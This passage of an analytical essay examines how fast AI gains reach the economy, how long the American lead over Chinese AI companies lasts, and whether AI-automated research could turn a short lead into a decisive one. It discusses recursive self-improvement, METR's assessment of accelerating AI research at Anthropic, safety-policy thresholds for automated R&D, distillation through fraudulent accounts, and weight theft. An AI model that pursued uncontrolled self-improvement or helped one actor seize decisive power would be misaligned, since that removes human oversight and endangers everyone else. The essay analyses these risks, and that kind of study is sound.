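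A simplified version with a single stage shows why an elasticity of 0.25 is low. Let output be Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is code and H is human review. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity (1 − 1/0.25). A, H and Y all start at 1. If AI raises code by 180 percent, to 2.8, and review stays the same, output rises to about 1.24. Even with unlimited code, output would reach only about 1.26, so further gains have to come from faster review.

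The study has acknowledged limits. It does not cover software that companies build for their own use, where many of the gains may be, and it measures quality only through downloads and ratings. The developers who chose to adopt a tool may also have differed from the others in ways that matching doesn't remove. But if adopters were keener, that would more likely inflate the estimated coding gains than hide a surge in releases.

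Other evidence supports the same pattern. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier trained to recognize AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of the Python functions American programmers published. It estimated that this raised output, measured by code contributions, by 3.6 percent. It also found that the American lead over other countries was modest and shrinking. In a randomized trial from 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower on projects they knew well. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the trial is weak evidence about AI today. But the review *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes other drawbacks. In one study it covers, an initial gain in speed came with a lasting increase in the complexity of the code, which makes it harder to maintain.

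### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain in general terms why gains like these arrive late. They divide progress into four stages that move at different speeds. Researchers can invent a better method in months. Companies then need time to turn it into a product, since a model that usually gets a task right may still be too unreliable to sell for that purpose. In slides presenting the paper, Narayanan says that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. Once a product exists, it can be adopted no faster than people, organizations and laws change.

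Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly "predicting" cases that doctors had already found. Nobody could have learned this from a benchmark, and hospitals had to discover it in use. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that high-stakes decisions, such as who gets bail, often still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods because people can check them.

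A government can't speed up most adoption by racing to get a better model sooner. A hospital that spends three years checking a diagnostic system is hardly affected by whether the system came out in March or in September. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry more about companies or governments deploying AI carelessly than about who invents it first. They treat careless deployment as a separate problem in each industry, which regulators can handle as they handle unsafe cars or drugs. As with nuclear reactors, regulation works best where the careless user suffers the consequences of an accident and can see that it happened.

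### The objection that AI can install itself

Critics reply that Narayanan and Kapoor have chosen the wrong comparison. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a group of AI forecasters, disputes six of their theses, beginning with the claim that advanced AI will diffuse slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that the effects of AI may come gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like past technologies such as electricity.

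Aschenbrenner makes this objection concrete in *Situational Awareness*, where he expects AI systems that work like a remote employee whom a company can hire. Factory owners had to redesign their factories around the electric motor themselves, which took decades. But companies already know how to take on a remote worker by giving her an email address, a login and a list of tasks. An AI system that could do the same job would fit into those arrangements. If it could also write its own instructions, connect itself to the company's software and train the staff, it would do much of the reorganizing that causes the dip in the J-curve, so the dip would be short.

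In the formula for software output, gains stop at about 26 percent when AI improves only the writing of code, but output would double if AI doubled both writing and review. On this argument, the bottleneck exists only because AI has not yet reached the stages that people do, and slow diffusion so far is weak evidence of what will happen when it does.

AI companies are the most favorable case for this view. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Factories took decades to make a comparable change. But Anthropic's staff build the tools they use, need no persuading and can check most results by running the code, so the company shows how fast adoption can be when it faces few obstacles. The percentage also counts only code,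 the stage of software development where Demirer and colleagues found the largest gains and the least connection to finished products. It doesn't measure how much AI has changed the pace of AI research.

Among software developers in general, AI agents are spreading fast. Microsoft counts 83,000 code submissions associated with AI agents on GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. If these agents could already replace a remote worker, companies should need fewer programmers for a given amount of software. Yet American employment of software developers was about 4 percent higher in March 2026 than a year earlier. Microsoft attributes this to companies wanting more software as it gets cheaper. That is plausible, so the employment figures cannot rule out very capable agents, but it also means that companies still need people to turn the extra code into something useful.

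If newer tools remove the human bottleneck, a larger share of the coding gain should reach users with each generation. In the figures from Demirer and colleagues, the gain in releases was 28 percent of the gain in commits with autocomplete (10 against 36), but only 17 percent with all three generations of tools together (30 against 180). Releases did rise with better tools, but code rose much faster, as one would expect if human review had hardly sped up. These results were published in May 2026, before the strongest current models came out, so newer agents may do better. Better agents would find it harder to fix the lack of extra use of new apps, because customers have limited time and attention.

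For now, the evidence favors Narayanan and Kapoor on output, and their critics on how quickly people who can easily check AI's work are adopting it. AI workers that install themselves are still a forecast, but it could come true quickly, and these statistics would then look very different.

| Figure to watch | Latest reading | Slow adoption predicts | Self-installing AI predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
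| Gain in releases against gain in commits (Demirer and colleagues) | 30% against 180% | The gap stays wide | Releases catch up |
| AI use in small and large firms (Poleg) | About a fifth against over a third | Small firms stay behind | Small firms catch up, since they no longer need specialists |
| Companies with any effect on operating profit (McKinsey) | No higher than a year earlier | Stays flat for years as use spreads | Rises soon after use does |
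| Core processes such as supply chains (MarketBeat) | Early | Take years of redesign | Change within months of a firm's first trial |

Small firms rarely have a technology department, so they would gain most from an AI system that sets itself up. Yet they were the ones whose use of AI didn't significantly grow in the first half of 2026.

It would also be useful to measure the time between a firm's adoption of AI and any improvement in its productivity, separately for firms that adopted in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If the J-curve is the right explanation and AI remains an ordinary general-purpose technology, each group should have a similar dip in productivity. If AI is starting to reorganize firms itself, the dip should get shorter with each group. This could show the change long before national productivity statistics do, and give governments some warning that a frontier lead had begun to matter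 more for the economy.

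## Measurements of the frontier lead: how long does being first last?

A frontier lead can help a country only while it lasts. Estimates of how far Chinese AI companies trailed American ones in 2026 run from about two months to about eight, and much of that spread comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

### How long one model stays on top

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It counted how many days each model since March 2023 held the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days. None of the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, held the lead for 100 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks.

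These figures make the lead look less stable than it was. OpenAI led for more than six months, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1 for 98. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored half a point higher. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even one well inside the margin of error. The six longest leads all belonged to models from OpenAI or Anthropic, both American companies, so the top spot can change hands every few weeks while one country leads throughout.

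### How long followers take to catch up

Researchers usually estimate a country's lead by comparing closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 came from Chinese companies. Those companies also have closed models, but these aren't necessarily better. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, slightly below the 151.6 of Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released three weeks later. Open-weight models are therefore a reasonable stand-in for Chinese models.

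Two government bodies have run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, covers two Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro across five fields and compared the results with DeepSeek's own reported results (CAISI, 2026).

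| Measured by | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and American models on 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | The same on long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
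| DeepSeek, as read by CAISI | The same model on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |

For each day in its study period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better. If the best open model on May 1 is level with the best closed model of January 1, the lag on May 1 is four months.

The measured lead depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI recalculated the scores on many random resamplings of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of them. This rule favors open models, because one that is probably worse can still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

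Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, the frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points (8 ÷ 14 × 12). Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate of the lag from this data than the headline figure of four.

CAISI uses a method from school exams, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task, so that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's final scale, every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released at almost the same time, scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times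 in ten.

### What biases the estimates

Developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included private tests. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points (90 percent to 96). On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, it trailed by 34 points (44 percent to 78). Part of this difference arises because GPQA scores are near the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap. But Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks than closed ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests.

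A gap can also look small because of the unit used to measure it. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed US models by 3 percent in October 2026, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. That figure compares two scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's best result was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4. Converting the 3 percent gap into months would require knowing how fast LiveBench scores rise.

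Unreleased models bias the measured lag in the same direction. Epoch AI lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without an index score, although AISI ranks Mythos Preview's gains in hacking among the largest it has seen. The public record also makes the lag three months too short if an American company tests a finished model for three months before releasing it and a Chinese company releases its own at once. AISI's tests probably overstate the lag slightly, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

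All of these methods give the age of the closed model that followers match today, so they count only leads that have already ended. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows this on a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. The 3.4 months doesn't measure how long followers will need to reach 60.

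AISI gives the same warning about its own figures. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large jumps in hacking in April 2026, and the earlier lags don't show that open models will match them on the same schedule. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, notes that K3's benchmark results, taken at face value, put it level with American models released only weeks before, but disputes that reading. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a wide gap in hacking. K3 averaged 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. This shortfall shows that general benchmarks can be misleading about a particular skill. It doesn't show that the American lead will last longer than earlier ones, because K3 came out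 only three months after the April jumps, which is less than the usual lag.

### What it costs to match an older model

Followers offer an older level of ability at a much lower price. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. AISI calculated these costs from advertised prices. Tasks that both models always solve are also the easier ones, so the saving on harder tasks may be smaller.

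American companies cut prices in the same way. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. A clinic that needs a model good enough to sort its letters can therefore wait a few months and choose a cheap one from either country. This supports the diffusion view's claim that few users need the best system.

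### How leads leak

Publication and open weights let competing labs learn from each other. Arbel and Tokson write that DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's open Llama models, and that Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques after R1 came out.

Distillation, or training a model on a competitor's outputs, saves a follower much of the work of finding good answers. Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about what one busy customer might produce, which helps explain why distillation is hard to stop. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it isn't a neutral source. Arbel and Tokson also point out that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence,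 because the model could have learned this from the many ChatGPT answers on the web.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may explain why Kimi K3 lags so far on hacking. The public versions of American models have safeguards that make them refuse many hacking requests, so a follower would have less to copy. If this is right, a company's safety measures can also lengthen its lead in the most dangerous skills.

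Companies also hire each other's researchers, who bring knowledge of which approaches failed, which papers seldom report. Theft is harder to measure. AI models sit in networked data centers owned by private companies, and Arbel and Tokson consider them easier targets than nuclear secrets in classified government buildings. They mention at least one known breach of a major AI company and think others may have gone unnoticed.

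Rivals also learn from seeing that a method works, as they did with OpenAI's o1. Arbel and Tokson argue that until that release, much of the American lead rested on chips, data and money. Once o1 had shown that a better method could bring large gains, they say, the contest moved to algorithms, where Chinese companies could develop new methods as well as follow others.

### Where leads have lasted, and whether computing power is one of them

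The decades-long leads in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips depend on factories and unwritten skills that a spy can't steal along with the plans. But someone who steals an AI model's weights has a working copy, if they have the computers to run it.

AI also depends directly on lithography, because the best AI chips are made with lithography machines. A lasting lead in making chips could therefore become a lasting lead in computing power. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and listed American export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

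Epoch AI's data suggest that greater computing power helps a developer reach a level of capability first more than it keeps followers from matching that level. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, more than eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but an error large enough to erase the difference is unlikely. The Bloomberg analyst Robert Lea similarly thinks DeepSeek's gains cast doubt on how long American technological supremacy can last.

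Computing power also matters after a model is built, because every user needs some of it. Suppose two countries have equally good models, but one has enough chips to serve 50 million office workers and the other only 10 million. The first can spread AI much further, but a comparison of their best models would hardly show this advantage. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon alone hold more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure. China, however, generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. A lead in chips would therefore be a real and possibly lasting advantage, but it would come from running AI for more people, which fits the diffusion view better than the idea of a race to the frontier.

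### What a lag in months means for capability

A model's time horizon, one measure of its ability, is the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to scaling01's estimate, the horizon for software engineering tasks doubles about every four months.

If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, a model that is six months behind is one and a half doublings behind, so the leader's model can do tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4)). If the leader's model can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, the follower's can do tasks of about 5.7 hours, a difference of roughly 10 hours. After a year, both lengths have doubled three times, to 128 hours for the leader and about 45 for the follower. The difference has grown to about 83 hours, although the follower is still six months behind.

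The ratio depends heavily on the doubling time as well as on the lag.

| Lag | Horizon doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 months | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

The table shows how many times longer the leader's tasks are than the follower's. When progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. If the lag shrank from eight months to six while the doubling time fell from four months to three, the gap in ability would stay at a factor of 4.

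The gap in hours grows partly because of the choice of scale. On Epoch AI's index the frontier rises in a straight line, so a fixed lag is a fixed gap in points. On either scale, the follower waits the same six months to be able to do a particular job. For example, if an engineering project takes a person 40 hours, the follower's model will be able to do it six months after the leader's. The lead's importance depends on what the leader can do with the ability in those six months.

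### What a short lead is worth

In ordinary business, a lead of four to eight months probably matters little, because firms have taken years to reorganize around new technology. Cheap open-weight models also spread the benefits of AI across countries, including the leader and its rivals. CSIS notes that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model in its customer service. If every use of AI were like ordinary business, such short leads would be strong evidence that being first brings little advantage.

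But a lag measures only how long a lead lasts, and a state might need very little time to use some leads. Suppose one state gains the ability to shut down another's military networks in June, and the other gains the same ability in December. The lag would be six months, as it is for customer service software. If the first state used its advantage in August and did lasting damage, catching up in December would help its rival little. Whether such a use is possible is a military question. A short lead could also grow if better AI sped up the leader's research enough. Past catch-up times can't rule this out, because they come from a period when people still did most of that research.

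The measurements also bear on how long a leader can slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei arguing that American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead, since otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. On the estimates above, that could be anywhere from two to eight months. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects their implicit answer is "the larger, the better", which would mean that no measurement could ever justify slowing down.

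Amodei's rule also assumes that Chinese companies would keep their speed if American ones slowed. They might not, because followers learn from leaders' papers, train on their models' answers and copy methods the leaders have shown to work. If the leaders stopped, followers would have less to learn from and would have to find the next step themselves with fewer chips. They might still find it, as DeepSeek's own inventions suggest, but probably more slowly than they caught up. If so, a pause could safely last longer than the measured lag. An American company that did fall behind could also catch up in the same ways, unless Chinese companies stopped publishing their models once they were ahead.

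## Growth theory: how an early AI lead could become decisive

A country gains little in ordinary business from leading the AI frontier by a few months. Opponents of the diffusion view reply that the leader could use its better AI systems to do AI research and extend its lead before rivals catch up. Growth theory can help show when this would happen.

### The case for a decisive lead

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive advantage as a lead big enough for "complete world domination". Most people who worry about such a lead have military power in mind. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines whether a country could gain one through economic growth alone.

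An AI company can expand its research staff by running more copies of a trained model, up to the limit its chips allow. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American company will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. The AI workers' only goal would be to make themselves smarter. Aschenbrenner thought that such researchers could fit a decade of progress in training methods into a year or less. If so, a company that automated its research six months before its rivals would be five years ahead of them, measured at the old pace, by the time they did the same.

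Amodei argued that a temporary American lead could become durable, partly because he expected export controls to keep China from buying the millions of chips that the best models would soon need.

Leads in AI have so far been short partly because researchers change jobs, publish papers and talk. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that these leaks would stop once AI systems did the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and spies would have no one useful to recruit. The commenter thinks a lead of years, or perhaps months, would then be enough to outgrow everyone else, provided that other countries did not attack or impose a very strong trade embargo.

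### What a one-year lead is worth

If two countries follow the same path one year apart, and output grows at a steady rate g, the leader's output is always e^g times the follower's. That ratio is 1.03 at 3 percent annual growth and 1.35 at 30 percent. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth of the world economy "explosive" above 30 percent a year. So even at that threshold, a country one year behind would produce about three quarters as much as the leader, as long as the growth rate stayed the same.

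The leader's output grows relative to the follower's if the growth rate itself rises with output. The simplest example is hyperbolic growth, Y = 1/(T − t), where Y is output, t is today's date and T is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. The growth rate is also 1/(T − t), so it rises as T approaches. A follower one time unit behind has output 1/(T − t + 1), so the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's is (T − t + 1)/(T − t), which also grows as T approaches.

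| Time left until the leader reaches T | Leader's growth rate | Output ratio, one-year lag | Output ratio, six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% a year | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 100% a year | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 year | 1,000% a year | 11 | 6 |

For any lag L, the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's is 1 + L/(T − t), so the leader is twice as large when the time left equals the lag. With a one-year lag, the leader is 1.2 times the follower's size five years before T, compared with 1.35 times under steady growth of 30 percent. The dispute therefore depends on whether growth keeps accelerating, and the size of an early lead is weak evidence about that.

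Forethought makes the same point with countries of different sizes. In its equation, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), a country that starts out larger also grows faster. If k = 0.02 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, they initially grow at 4 percent and 2 percent a year. After 20 years the larger one has 6 times the output of the smaller, and after 24 years it has 26 times.

Nobody expects infinite output, so some limit must end the acceleration. If both countries hit the same limit, the follower reaches it a year after the leader and the ratio of their outputs falls back to 1. Forethought accepts this but adds that the leader could make its lead permanent by seizing something nobody can copy, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. Accelerating growth alone gives a large but brief lead, which the leader would have to use before the follower caught up.

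The last column of the table gives the advantage that remains if a leader with a one-year lead pauses for six months, with T moved back by the length of the pause. The leader loses little at first (1.1 instead of 1.2) and much more near the end (6 instead of 11). If both countries pause for six months, the lag stays at one year and the ratios don't change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic similarly holds that a pause by one company would only change who leads, so it wants a way for companies in several countries to slow down and verify that the others have done so.

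### When research speeds itself up

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from a standard model of innovation to find out when AI progress would accelerate in this way. They track algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train a model of the same ability. Higher efficiency usually makes the next discovery harder, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. But it also produces more capable AI systems, which can do more of the research.

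Cunningham and colleagues express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of discovery changes when efficiency rises by 1 percent, and add the two together. Growth slows if the sum is below 1, stays steady if it is exactly 1, and accelerates by itself if it is above 1. The hyperbola in the table has a sum of 2. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect of existing knowledge is well below 1, which is why companies there need more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. For growth to accelerate by itself, the effect of AI would have to be large enough to raise the sum above 1.

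They call the result self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and chips stays fixed. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people define it in such different ways. Two of them explain in a note (METR, 2026) that some writers use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for fully autonomous improvement. Some feedback clearly exists already, and the disagreement that matters for the diffusion view is about how strong it is.

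Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength with three numbers whose product must exceed 1:

- The return to research effort, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.
- The gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which nobody has measured well.
- The response of the index to algorithmic efficiency, which they put at about 6.5.

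The middle number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than about 15 percent more productive.

The actual gain per point seems smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold.

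Their calculation leaves out feedback through the economy. Better AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. Davidson argues that a similar loop explains why world growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years. More output supported more people, who found more ideas, which raised output again. The loop ended when richer societies stopped having more children. AI could restore it, because a country could use its output to build more AI workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

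### Is progress accelerating already?

Most of the direct evidence comes from Anthropic. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that by the company's own measure, Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The share of research that Claude leads can also rise a great deal without making the research much faster. In September, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

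By November the evidence had shifted. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's AI research, using internal data, benchmark results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with high uncertainty.

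That report also lists METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Outsiders can't examine the case closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

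Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain, so the change is mostly a forecast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

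A doubled pace of progress doesn't show that growth is hyperbolic. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why, using a reproduction number like the one in epidemiology. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in the next development cycle, and when it is below 1, the effect dies out. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can rise above 1 before anyone notices faster progress.

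One reason for a temporary burst of speed is that companies have only just started using AI heavily in research. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used for coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Another OpenAI chart, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. A company can make this shift only once, and further gains then have to come from better models or more spending.

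The latest staff surveys at Anthropic allow a rough check. Employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure of a few months earlier. If the increase took four months, and the models were improving at 1.9 times Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, they gained about 9 points. Reported productivity would then have risen about 8 percent per point, close to the earlier 9 percent and well below 15. This could easily be wrong, because self-reports are unreliable, both assumptions are mine, and Anthropic's index may differ from Epoch AI's.

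Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration since 2023 in three of four broader measures of AI progress. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for models that reason at length before answering, which suggests a single change of speed. But other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the shape of the acceleration is unsettled. The analysis covers public models, whereas METR's estimate includes unreleased ones.

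AI systems working alone contribute less than these speeds suggest. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already optimized in dozens of steps. The models contributed little, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest to people. Stronger models have come out since, but according to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR concluded in November that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He says METR also thinks the pace could accelerate further by default.

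### Bottlenecks and rivals

Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes how the slowest step limits a process. If human code review takes a tenth of the total time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the work can go at most ten times as fast. At Anthropic, human review has already become the slow step.

The computation needed for experiments could be a tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computation OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs. A company that suddenly had a hundred thousand AI researchers would have no more chips than before to test their ideas, so many of them would have to wait. We don't know how far better ideas can make up for fewer experiments, because the one attempt to estimate it that Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive.

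Arbel and Tokson expect the final limits to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, and China may have the advantage in some of these. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. But World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Anthropic thinks energy or chips are unlikely to cause a stall because it sees no flattening yet, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in either. Bottlenecks are a reasonable prediction, but the available data don't yet confirm it.

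Diminishing returns could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, then making that process a hundred times cheaper cuts the total cost only by about half (from 2 units to 1.01). Progress is very fast for a while, then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

Arbel and Tokson also reply that rivals will catch up once their own systems enter the self-improvement loop, unless returns are exponential. The lag calculation shows that the exception should be hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth would preserve the leader's relative advantage without enlarging it, but under hyperbolic growth a follower that enters the loop a year later keeps falling further behind until the leader hits a limit. The follower therefore also has to shorten the lag by copying. If copying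 cuts the lag from a year to three months, the ratio of leader to follower a tenth of a year before T is 3.5 instead of 11.

It is uncertain whether copying would continue. Graylin mentions reports that unauthorized people gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and an accidental leak of the source code of its programming tool. Distillation would also remain possible as long as companies sold access to their models. But companies can also keep more secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details would give others a roadmap for going faster. If the method that speeds up research stays inside one company, the past record of rivals catching up quickly is a poorer guide to the future.

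### Why dominance also needs output

Faster AI research doesn't automatically produce more goods. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which help the rest of the economy. They expect narrow abilities to accelerate first, because checking whether a training method runs faster is easier than checking whether a business strategy is good. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

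A country trying to outgrow the rest of the world must also account for trade among other countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought reasons that if the countries producing the other three quarters traded with each other and had the same AI, they would form a larger economy and grow faster. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Forethought finds this plausible because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. A 25 percent share cannot grow eightfold, so Forethought presumably multiplied the ratio of American to foreign output, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73 percent of world output. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

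Even then, no country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about lithography machines before it could make more advanced chips. Forethought imagines all sides losing two thirds of their output in the short term, a loss a country might accept if its economy were doubling every year.

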